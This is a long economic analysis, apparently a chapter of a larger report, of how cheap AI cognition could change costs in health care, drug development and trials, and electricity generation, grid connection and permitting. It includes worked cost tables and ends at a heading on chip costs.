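Optimists expect patients to replace many visits with AI and catch illnesses earlier. Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School told Axios in *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) that the focus on billing will fade and that more proactive, precise care will mean fewer sick people and lower costs. Patients can ask a chatbot about a rash without their clinic's permission, so the switch from visits to AI could come faster than payment reform.

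Replacing visits to doctors' offices with AI can directly save only a fairly small share of health spending. Americans make about a billion of these visits a year. At $150 each, they cost $150 billion, or about 3% of health spending, so replacing half of them would save about 1.4%. The tests, drugs and operations that follow a visit cost much more than the visit, so the effect on total spending depends mainly on whether AI leads to more or fewer of them.

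Experience with telephone and video consultations suggests that cheaper visits can lead people to use more care. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, studied patients with coughs, sore throats and similar illnesses. Only 12% of the remote visits replaced a visit elsewhere, and the rest were new. Each remote visit was cheaper than an office visit, but annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per user.

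AI consultations are even cheaper, which changes the calculation. Suppose 100 patients each pay $4 for an AI consultation, and 12 of them skip a $150 office visit as a result. The consultations cost $400 and save $1,800, for a net saving of $1,400. The other 88 consultations, which didn't replace a visit, would cancel out that saving if they led to an average of $16 each in further tests and treatment, equivalent to one $500 scan for every 31 of them.

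That 12% may be too low for AI. Remote doctors in the study treated minor illnesses that people often leave untreated, whereas an AI that can renew a prescription replaces a contact the patient would otherwise need. An AI could also talk people out of unnecessary scans, if its makers and the patients' insurers want it to. But people use more care when it costs them less. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s and early 1980s, care for families who paid almost the full price up to a yearly limit cost about 30% less in total than care for families who got it free. Average health was largely the same in both groups, though free care helped some poorer patients with conditions such as high blood pressure.

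Higher spending can therefore accompany a benefit. Someone who learns from a chatbot that they need treatment for high blood pressure adds to national health spending this year and may avoid a stroke later. They paid less for advice, even though total spending rose. More referrals also mean more work for the people who perform scans and operations, and AI does not increase the number of those workers.

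### Why Canada would save less

Comparison with Canada shows how much of American healthcare paperwork depends on the payment system. Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler (2020), in *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017*, estimated that administration accounted for 34% of health spending in the United States and 17% in Canada. Their definition is broad, and they have long campaigned for a single public insurer, but a narrower comparison by Richman, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) also found higher costs in the United States. Processing the bill for an operation in hospital cost $215 at an American site and $6 at a Canadian one.

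Each Canadian province pays for most doctors' and hospital care through a single public plan. Doctors bill the plan at published rates, and hospitals receive much of their money as a yearly budget, so hospitals have less reason to document each patient's complications for payment. The United States could remove much of the work that insurers and providers put into payment disputes by simplifying payment in this way, with or without AI, though insurers' reviews also block some wasteful treatment.

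If administration's share of healthcare costs in Canada is half the American share, and the other costs keep their proportions, cognition makes up about 29% of the cost of care there, against 39% in the United States. Free cognition would save Canada a smaller fraction of its costs, but more of the saving would be real, because fewer Canadian clerks work against each other. A hospital on a fixed budget would probably use the money to treat more patients. Canadians wait months for many operations, so this might shorten their waits if the hospital could find enough surgeons and nurses.

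## Discovery, trials and approval of new medicines

The healthcare estimates counted drugs mostly as supplies, although many pills cost very little to make. Much of the expense of a new drug comes before it goes on sale. Researchers look for a promising molecule, test it in animals and then run trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in a few hundred patients to see whether it works, and phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

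AI can do much of the thinking involved in developing a drug, but researchers can learn some things only by waiting to see what happens in living patients. For example, finding out whether a drug protects the lungs for a year takes at least a year. This wait is unavoidable time, the part of a project's duration that more thinking can't shorten.

### What an approved drug costs

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) used data from thousands of trial contracts signed between 2000 and 2018 to estimate that a company spends about $173 million in cash on a drug that succeeds. Only 8.5% of the candidates that enter the stage before human trials reach the market, and paying for the failures raises the cost to $516 million. Investors also wait years for their money, and a return of 11% a year after inflation brings the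 total to $879 million. The table splits these totals by stage, in millions of 2018 dollars, using the study's inputs.

| Stage | One successful drug | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal studies | 12 | 139 | 353 |
| Phase 1 | 7 | 57 | 110 |
| Phase 2 | 21 | 101 | 164 |
| Phase 3 | 89 | 154 | 192 |
| FDA review and studies after approval | 44 | 65 | 60 |
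| Total | 173 | 516 | 879 |

Failed candidates account for 39% of the full cost of a new drug, and the cost of capital accounts for 41%. Discovery and animal studies are cheap for each candidate, but companies pay for about 12 candidates per approval and then wait some eight years for a return.

This first row is also the least certain, because companies don't publish what they spend on each candidate before human trials. Sertkaya and colleagues extrapolated the figure from an older industry survey and did not separate discovery from animal studies. A 2010 estimate, cited in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, was $281 million in cash per approved drug for both, with about a fifth spent on animal and other preclinical tests. The same ratio would divide the $353 million into roughly $280 million for discovery and $70 million for animal studies.

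Lower development costs would mostly bring more drugs to market, including some for diseases where sales wouldn't cover today's costs. They would not necessarily make drugs cheaper. The industry spent about 18% of its sales on research and development in 2019. A company with a patent charges what buyers will pay, and money it has already spent doesn't change the most profitable price.

### Why phase 2 matters so much

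Only 36% of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3. If a better understanding of disease doubled that to 72%, companies would need half as many candidates for each approval, and the cost per approval of all work through phase 2 would fall from $627 million to about $314 million. Eliminating the cost of discovery would save less, about $280 million, and even free machine cognition could not eliminate all of it, because chemists would still have to make the molecules and test them on cells.

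Raising phase 2 success from 36% to 50% would save about $177 million, less than the $280 million that free discovery would save. The rate would have to reach roughly 65% to match it. These figures also assume that the extra drugs reaching phase 3 succeed there as often as drugs do now.

### The record of AI-discovered drugs

An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found that 63 companies had put 117 AI-enabled drugs into human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty of the drugs had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed a later phase.

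In early results, AI-generated molecules did better than usual in phase 1 trials but about as well as usual in phase 2. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. In phase 2, around 40% succeeded, which is close to normal. A newer comparison, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), covers only small companies. It reports a phase 1 success rate of 75% for their AI-enabled drugs, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. Phase 2 rates were about the same for both groups, and too few AI-enabled drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

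*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests why AI may help more in phase 1 trials than in phase 2. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with these properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target in the body helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection that even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect cautious choices, because most AI programmes work on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely.

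If the advantage is real, raising phase 1 success from 60% to 75% would save about $91 million per approved drug on the figures above, or a tenth of the total. It would do little to speed up development, though. Roland reports that development times across the industry lengthened in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients.

### Rentosertib's four years

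Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, the amount of air patients could exhale rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The trial had four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people. Several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials.

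Insilico's phase 3 trial dosed its first patient in September 2026, and its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, said it can get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company's schedule ends with approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

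| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 |
| Following the last patient for a year | 12 |
| Analysing the results and applying for approval | 4 |
| FDA review | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

Only the 12 months of follow-up are strictly unavoidable. Enrolment takes more than twice as long. The schedule assumes each of the roughly 50 participating hospitals finds a suitable patient every four months. Software that searched medical records for eligible patients could speed up enrolment, though patients would still have to agree and travel to the hospital. AI could also shorten the four months of analysis and paperwork.

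### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. If AI supplied far more talent, many such discoveries could proceed in parallel, and Amodei guesses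 that the rate would rise at least tenfold.

He grants that growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months and human trials often take years. He also grants that some discoveries have to wait for others and that trials involve a good deal of bureaucracy. For these reasons he doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in about nine months.

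The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the size of the effect. If rentosertib worked three times as well as its trial assumes, about 36 patients could show a benefit instead of 320. At the planned pace, enrolling them would take three months, and approval could come after 25 months instead of 48. The trial would still need a year of follow-up. A small trial can also miss dangerous side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000.

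In a later interview, Amodei suggested that better drugs might let trials take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict these drugs' effects unusually well, and 84% of their phase 3 trials succeed, against 58% for drugs in general. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are rare, so it typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

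Some of that time is avoidable. If 1% of participants break a bone each year and the trial needs 300 fractures, it will take three years with 10,000 people or one year with 30,000. The larger trial costs more and, because it ends sooner, cannot show whether the drug still works, or does harm, in its third year. COVID vaccine trials avoided most of this problem because infections were common and appeared within weeks.

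Teslo also doubts that AI will soon predict which drugs work. Most AI models learn from data on cells and animals, and those results often don't hold in people. Better data can come only from more human trials. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or simulations, but researchers would still have to check their predictions against human results.

These objections weaken his point about parallel work less than his idea of a one-year trial. A hundred drugs can go through eight years of testing at the same time, so the unavoidable testing time delays the first cures but doesn't limit how many eventually arrive. A shortage of volunteers could limit that number. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, one approval takes roughly 5,000 trial participants, including those in failed trials. Ten times as many drugs would need ten times as many volunteers unless success rates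 rose or the drugs worked much better.

### Desk work in trials and the FDA's new rules

Trials involve plenty of desk work. Staff design the study, choose hospitals, match patients to the entry criteria, check incoming data for errors and write the documents that regulators require. Money also goes on nurses, scans, blood tests and the drug itself. If desk work made up a third of the cost of the three trial phases, a share made up for illustration, making it free would save about $155 million, or 18% of the development cost per approved drug. Enrolling patients faster would save more. Cutting a year from phase 3 would save about $75 million in capital costs alone, because investors would get their money back sooner.

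The FDA has changed several of its own requirements, including the number of trials it expects. It traditionally asked for two large trials that each showed a benefit. In February 2026, two senior officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one such trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough. An average phase 3 trial enrols 630 patients at about $53,000 each, so dropping one would save $34 million in cash, or about $72 million once failures and the cost of capital are included. The average saving will be smaller because many drugs already needed only one trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that approvals since 2017 had most often rested on a single study.

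A second trial makes it less likely that a useless drug passes by luck. Such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. The benefit of a second trial depends on how many useless drugs companies test. If half of the drugs entering phase 3 work, and a trial detects 90% of those, about 3% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. That share rises to 20% if only a tenth of the drugs entering phase 3 work. The FDA accepts this reasoning in its draft guidance, which allows for stricter tests when a drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). AI that picked better candidates would therefore make the one-trial rule safer.

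A phase 1 trial takes up to two years in the United States but nine months in China, according to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Much of the American delay must therefore be avoidable. The agency has clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before phase 1, and expects this to save companies 6 to 12 months. That would save about $19 million to $37 million in capital costs per approved drug. In September it launched a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications for first human trials (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The FDA is also working with AstraZeneca and Amgen to test a system that sends trial data to its reviewers in real time. Nobody has yet shown that it shortens development (Schell, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*).

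None of these changes makes a disease progress faster, but regulators can sometimes accept an earlier sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, without waiting to see how long they lived, and national death rates later confirmed the benefit. AI could help find new surrogate endpoints, but someone has to prove that they predict real outcomes. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, held up by scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process. In its draft guidance, the FDA still prefers direct measures of how patients fare when these are feasible.

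### Medicines that replace hospital care

Surgeons used to remove part of the stomach to treat severe ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers, and a short course of antibiotics now cures most of these patients. Free machine cognition would have made the operation somewhat cheaper, but the discovery made most of these operations unnecessary, along with the nursing, hospital beds and supplies they required.

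Cost shares don't capture this effect because they describe today's care. In the earlier example, free cognition cut the price of a $15,000 hospital stay by 30% to 40%. A medicine that prevents the stay saves the full $15,000, including the $5,700 of hands-on work that AI could not do. If the medicine costs $500 per patient, it pays for itself when it prevents at least one stay for every 30 people who take it. Amodei expects cures on a large scale to improve Medicare's finances, since much of American health spending goes to older people with serious illnesses.

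Many new medicines don't save money in this way. As Amodei notes, the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has significant side effects. Patients usually receive such a drug on top of other care. People who survive one disease also live to need treatment for others, which reduces the saving. A hospital with fewer patients still has to maintain its building, so its costs fall more slowly than its admissions.

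The company that owns a cure may also keep most of the saving at first. If a single dose reliably prevents a $15,000 hospital stay, an insurer would pay up to $15,000 for it, however little it costs to make. When the patent expires, rivals can sell copies and the price can fall close to the cost of production. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin, so a drug that spends ten years in testing and review has about ten years of protected sales left. Faster trials would bring the cure to patients sooner, but cheap copies would not arrive any earlier unless patent rules changed.

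## Power plants, grids and the wait to connect them

Much of the delay in building an American power plant comes from waiting behind other projects to connect to the grid, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. A queue forms when applications arrive faster than an office can decide them. If the office has 300 pending and decides 100 a year, a new applicant waits three years.

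Developers in an approval queue wait for desk work, such as an engineering study or a permit decision, so faster analysis may shorten the wait. Buyers in an equipment queue wait for a manufacturer to build something, such as a gas turbine, so the wait depends on how fast factories can produce it. Both waits can raise electricity bills by keeping new supply off the grid, though neither appears as an item on the bill.

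### What a monthly bill pays for

A typical American household uses about 870 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month and pays roughly $150. The table gives an approximate breakdown of that bill, based on the shares of the average price published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office.

| Part of the bill | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $78 | Power plants and their fuel |
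| Transmission | $18 | High-voltage lines |
| Distribution | $42 | Local wires, poles and transformers |
| Other | $12 | Taxes, billing, efficiency and aid programmes |

Households paid 33% more per kWh for electricity in 2025 than in 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Utility Dive (2026). Most of that increase was general inflation. After inflation, the average price for all customers, including businesses, rose only 3% and was 6% lower than in 2010.

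Price changes in some regions differed greatly from the average. California's prices rose by more than six cents per kWh after inflation. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that Pacific coast households would use 660 kWh a month in summer 2026. At that level, six cents per kWh adds about $40 to the monthly bill. Berkeley Lab attributes much of California's increase to spending on transmission and distribution, often to prevent wildfires. Customers with solar panels also buy less from the grid, so utilities spread their fixed costs over fewer kWh.

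Elsewhere the cost of generation matters more. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) identifies natural gas as a driver of electricity prices in 2021–2025, when extreme weather and growing exports made gas prices volatile. Kelser (2026), in *U.S. Residential Electricity Prices on the Rise*, compared about 100 utilities and found that household prices rose most mainly at companies that own wires but no power plants, especially in New York and the mid-Atlantic. That doesn't prove the cost of the wires caused the increases, because these companies also buy power on the wholesale market and pass on its cost.

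State regulators usually let a utility charge enough to cover its approved costs plus a return on its investments. Savings on desk work therefore reach customers only when regulators next review prices. Utilities also earn more by building than by cutting office costs. Utility Dive reports that they asked for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, and that between 2021 and 2025 regulators granted 64% of the money requested.

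### What a power plant costs to build

Berkeley Lab put the typical cost of a large American solar farm completed in 2024 at about $1,600 per kilowatt of capacity. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, said in 2025 that his company had built a gas plant for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 and that a similar one would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. The newest American reactors, two units at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt, and started up about seven years late.

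The table splits these totals into their parts. The splits are rough estimates, because published studies group the items in different ways.

| Cost per kilowatt | Solar farm | Gas plant | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | $1,000 | $1,300 | $3,600 |
| Site labour | $200 | $500 | $4,400 |
| Engineering, supervision and management | $160 | $240 | $3,700 |
| Land | $30 | $20 | under $50 |
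| Finance and profit | $120 | $260 | $3,600 |
| Approval and grid connection | $90 | $80 | $400 |
| Total | $1,600 | $2,400 | $15,700 |

The totals are not a ranking of the three technologies, because a solar farm produces about a quarter of its maximum output over a year, a reactor produces more than 90%, and a gas plant also has to buy fuel.

If AI did all the engineering and management and half of the approval work for free, and builders changed nothing else, the solar farm would cost 13% less, the gas plant 12% less and the nuclear plant 25% less. The nuclear figure is too high because some supervisors must be on site. The solar figure leaves out desk work done by the equipment's suppliers. If that work makes up 22% of the equipment's cost, as in the hypothetical supply chain for building materials, the solar saving rises to about 27%.

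Even a large saving on construction would lower a household's electricity bill only modestly. If every cost of generation fell by 13%, a $150 bill would fall by about $10. Fuel makes up a good part of generation costs, and AI can't redesign an existing plant to run without it.

### The same panels on an Australian roof

Rooftop solar shows how much of a price can come from sales and permitting. Before subsidies, an American household pays roughly $3 per watt for a system, while an Australian household pays roughly $1. The table gives an approximate breakdown for a 7-kilowatt system, in US dollars.

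| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, inverter and mounting | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Installation labour | $2,500 | $1,300 |
| Finding and persuading customers | $4,000 | $500 |
| Permits, inspections and connection | $1,500 | $200 |
| Overhead, taxes and profit | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $21,000 | $7,000 |

Hardware accounts for only $3,000 of the $14,000 difference, and part of that comes from US taxes on imported panels. An Australian installer can usually put up a small system without a building permit and get the network operator's consent through an online form. An American installer may face different paperwork in each town, wait weeks for approval and lose customers who change their minds while they wait. Those lost sales raise overhead and selling costs on the jobs that go ahead.

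About a third of Australian houses already have solar panels, so installers there find many customers through neighbours' recommendations. American installers spend heavily on advertising and door-to-door sales. AI could make each sales call almost free, but because companies compete for the same homeowners, they might make more calls and end up spending about as much as before.

Even if AI eliminated the American costs of selling and permitting, the system would still cost $15,500, more than twice the Australian price. Lower overhead would narrow the gap further. Australia reached its price without advanced AI, mainly through simple rules and a large, competitive market.

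Automation can speed up permitting where the rules are simple. The US government's renewable energy laboratory developed SolarAPP+, a program that checks standard rooftop solar designs against the building code and immediately issues permits for those that pass. In 2023, a typical project using it finished permitting and inspection 14.5 working days sooner than one that went through the traditional process. SolarAPP+ uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and it depends as much on local governments agreeing to approve any design that passes, known as by-right approval, as on the automated check.

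### Why reactors need so much engineering

Nuclear plants seem to be where cheap machine cognition could cut costs most, because so much of their cost is engineering and supervision. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied five decades of American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although builders normally expect costs to fall with practice. Indirect costs, such as engineers' office work, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for more than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987.

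The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a nuclear reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to safety regulation. They also found that workers' hourly output on recent projects was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

Builders often start before engineers have finished the detailed drawings. When a pipe turns out to clash with a cable tray, someone has to change the design, check that it still meets the licence and revise the work plan. Meanwhile, the crew may stand idle and interest keeps accruing on the loan. AI could find many clashes before construction and handle the remaining changes in hours, which would reduce site labour and finance costs as well as engineering costs.

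If better planning halved the engineering and finance costs in the table and cut site labour by a third, the plant's cost would fall by about $5,100 per kilowatt, to $10,600. That would save more than free engineering alone, but it assumes that crews can work as fast as the plans allow. South Korea kept its costs down by building similar reactors repeatedly, with many of the same companies and workers. An American builder that starts one plant a decade has little chance to do the same, even with excellent designs.

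### Waiting for a grid connection

A new power plant also needs permission to connect. Grid operators study whether its output would overload any lines, what new equipment the grid would need and who should pay for it. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) calls the lists of projects going through this process interconnection queues.

At the end of 2025, grid connection queues held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of proposed power plants and storage, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's figures. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years, and the median wait from application to operation was more than five years. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

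These lists greatly overstate how much developers will build. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was running. Many applied for several sites to find out which would be cheapest to connect. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement, perhaps because they can't get land, a buyer for their power or a loan.

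Withdrawals delay the projects that remain. Suppose ten solar farms share a $200 million line upgrade, at $20 million each. If four withdraw, the grid operator has to study whether the other six still need the upgrade. If they do, each owes about $33 million, and the higher charge may lead another developer to withdraw, which requires another study.

The queues have shrunk since peaking at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Federal reforms that took effect in most regions in 2024 made operators study projects in groups and raised the cost of holding a place in line. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that another 245 GW left in the first half of 2026 while 224 GW joined, leaving 1,919 GW in June, and that timelines have shortened. The reforms and market changes are more likely causes than AI, though Berkeley Lab says it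 is too early to know the reforms' full effect.

Pearl Street Technologies used its specialised grid simulation software to repeat a study by MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. The software produced similar results in 10 days, while the original study had taken nearly two years. The software is not a language model, but its speed shows that the calculations need not take years. Repeating an old study is easier than running a new one, however, because someone has already corrected the applicants' data and nobody withdraws halfway through.

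Berkeley Lab notes that many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for connection studies, but its summary contains no measured time savings. If studies became instant, the wait to begin operating might fall from five years to about two. But AI would also make applications cheaper to prepare, and developers could then submit more speculative ones, which would make deposits and deadlines even more important.

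### Waiting for turbines and transformers

A developer with a signed grid connection agreement may still not have a turbine to connect. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, expected to end 2025 with 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots, and planned to produce about 20 GW a year from the middle of 2026. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take four years. At 24 GW a year, the company's goal for 2028, it would take three years and four months.

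Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Manufacturers need special steel and workers who can wind copper coils by hand. They have seen demand collapse before, notably after the gas-plant boom around 2000, so they hesitate to build factories that might stand idle in ten years.

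Suppose permission takes three years and a turbine takes four. A developer who orders the turbine only after getting permission waits seven years, so instant approval would save three. A developer who orders the turbine on the day they apply waits four years, so instant approval would save no time, though it would still reduce the risk of paying a deposit on a turbine they never get permission to use.

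Faster approval would also send more buyers to the turbine makers. Proposed gas capacity in the connection queues rose by 86% in 2025, to 253 GW. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need more than twelve years to make turbines for all of it, though other companies make turbines too and developers will abandon many of these plants. While the shortage lasts, manufacturers can charge more, so a developer who saves money on engineering may bid more for the turbine. More expensive turbines are one reason a gas plant costs about three times what it did in 2022.

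AI can reduce the need for new equipment by getting more from what exists. A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day, so software that tracks the weather can raise its limit hour by hour. This helps when the line is the constraint, but a region with too few power plants still needs more turbines.

### Environmental reviews and nuclear licences

Some energy projects also wait for federal review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or permit. Full environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average in an older White House report, and a quarter took more than six, according to TechInformed. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) cites a more recent average of 4.2 years and about 1,700 pages.

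Language models can help write 1,700 pages, but the measured saving so far is small. In early 2026, OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that AI agents could save experts one to five hours on each subsection of a review, up to about 15% of the drafting time. If drafting took a third of the 4.2 years, a 15% saving would shorten the review by about two and a half months. Stronger models could save much more drafting time, but they couldn't replace a year of counting migrating birds, and agencies would still have to consult the public and each other.

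A nuclear developer has even more to write. NuScale spent about $500 million preparing the application for its first small reactor and supplied about two million pages of supporting documents. Technology companies have reported that AI greatly speeds up such drafting, but their reports don't show that regulators decide any sooner.

Regulators have become faster in at least one case. In December 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Strong political pressure for quicker decisions and the staff assigned to the project could explain the difference, even if AI didn't help.

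### The permitting law of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. EconoTimes reports that the act gives agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents will have 150 days to sue over an energy project, down from five years.

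The permitting law President Trump signed also protects permits that agencies have already issued and expands federal authority to approve certain large transmission lines, according to Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) includes sections on speeding up connection queues, licensing nuclear plants and upgrading wires along existing routes.

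Oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers and many unions supported the bill. Environmental groups argued that it weakens safeguards and makes gas pipelines easier to approve. Geman (2026) reports in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that several Native American groups still opposed it after senators changed the provisions on historic sites.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimates that finishing impact statements within two years would eventually lower a household's electricity bills by $178 to $251. If that is a yearly saving, it equals 10% to 14% of a $1,800 annual bill, far more than the cost of the paperwork. The estimate therefore depends on faster approval leading to more investment and cheaper supply. Turbine and transformer shortages could delay that investment, and many solar farms on private land never needed a federal impact statement.

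AI may help agencies meet the new deadlines, but it also helps opponents find errors, as it does with housing projects. A 150-day limit therefore hinders opponents less than it would have five years ago. The law's results won't be visible for some time. EconoTimes reports that agencies have 180 days to change their procedures, which takes them to about June 2027. The federal energy regulator has 18 months to write a new rule on planning power plants and transmission together.

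### Who pays for AI's electricity

AI is also a reason these queues matter more than they used to. Candelon and colleagues report that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres worldwide would double their use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. That is growth of nearly 16% a year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA expects delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment and chip components to limit growth, so some planned data centres will not open on time.

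A large new customer can lower or raise everyone else's price. Suppose a utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kWh, an average of 10 cents per kWh. If the grid has room for a data centre that uses another billion kWh, the average falls to 9.1 cents. If the data centre needs new lines that cost $200 million a year, the average rises to 10.9 cents. What each customer pays depends on how regulators divide the cost.

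Berkeley Lab's 2025 study found that US states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices. North Dakota's demand grew sharply, partly because of data centres, and its inflation-adjusted prices fell. But most of that period came before the worst equipment shortages, and companies may choose to put data centres where power is already cheap and plentiful.

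Data centres have raised costs in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the following year, and then reached a cap of about $330. PJM's independent monitor attributed nearly half the cost of three successive auctions, $23.1 billion, to existing and expected data centres.

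That comes to roughly one cent per kWh when spread over the three years and PJM's annual consumption of about 800 terawatt-hours. For a household that uses 870 kWh a month, it is $8 to $9 a month. The amount varies a good deal, partly because some utilities in the region own their power plants, which shields their customers from the auction. Owners of existing plants that sell into the auction receive the higher price even if they build nothing new.

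The new permitting law makes data centres pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. This provision alone would not protect households from the auction price, which is a payment for power plants. Poorer households feel any increase most. Utility Dive reports that a third of those earning less than $50,000 a year spend at least 5% of their income on electricity. Since 2019, the share of income spent on electricity has risen most in Washington, D.C., Pennsylvania, California and Maryland, all of which except California are in PJM's region. Spending on local wires has also gone up there, so data centres are only part of the explanation.

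So far, AI has made electricity more expensive for many households in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and may have made it slightly cheaper in places with spare capacity. Savings from using AI for studies and permits are still too small or too recent to show up in prices.

Data centres could ease the problem by using less power at the few times when the grid is short of it. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the American power system could supply 76 GW of new demand without more power plants if those customers cut their annual use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular lines, so the real figure is probably lower. A data centre could make these cuts by pausing the training of a model or moving the work to another region for a few hours, which avoids the four-year wait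 for a new turbine.

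## Design, factories and profit margins in the cost of chips

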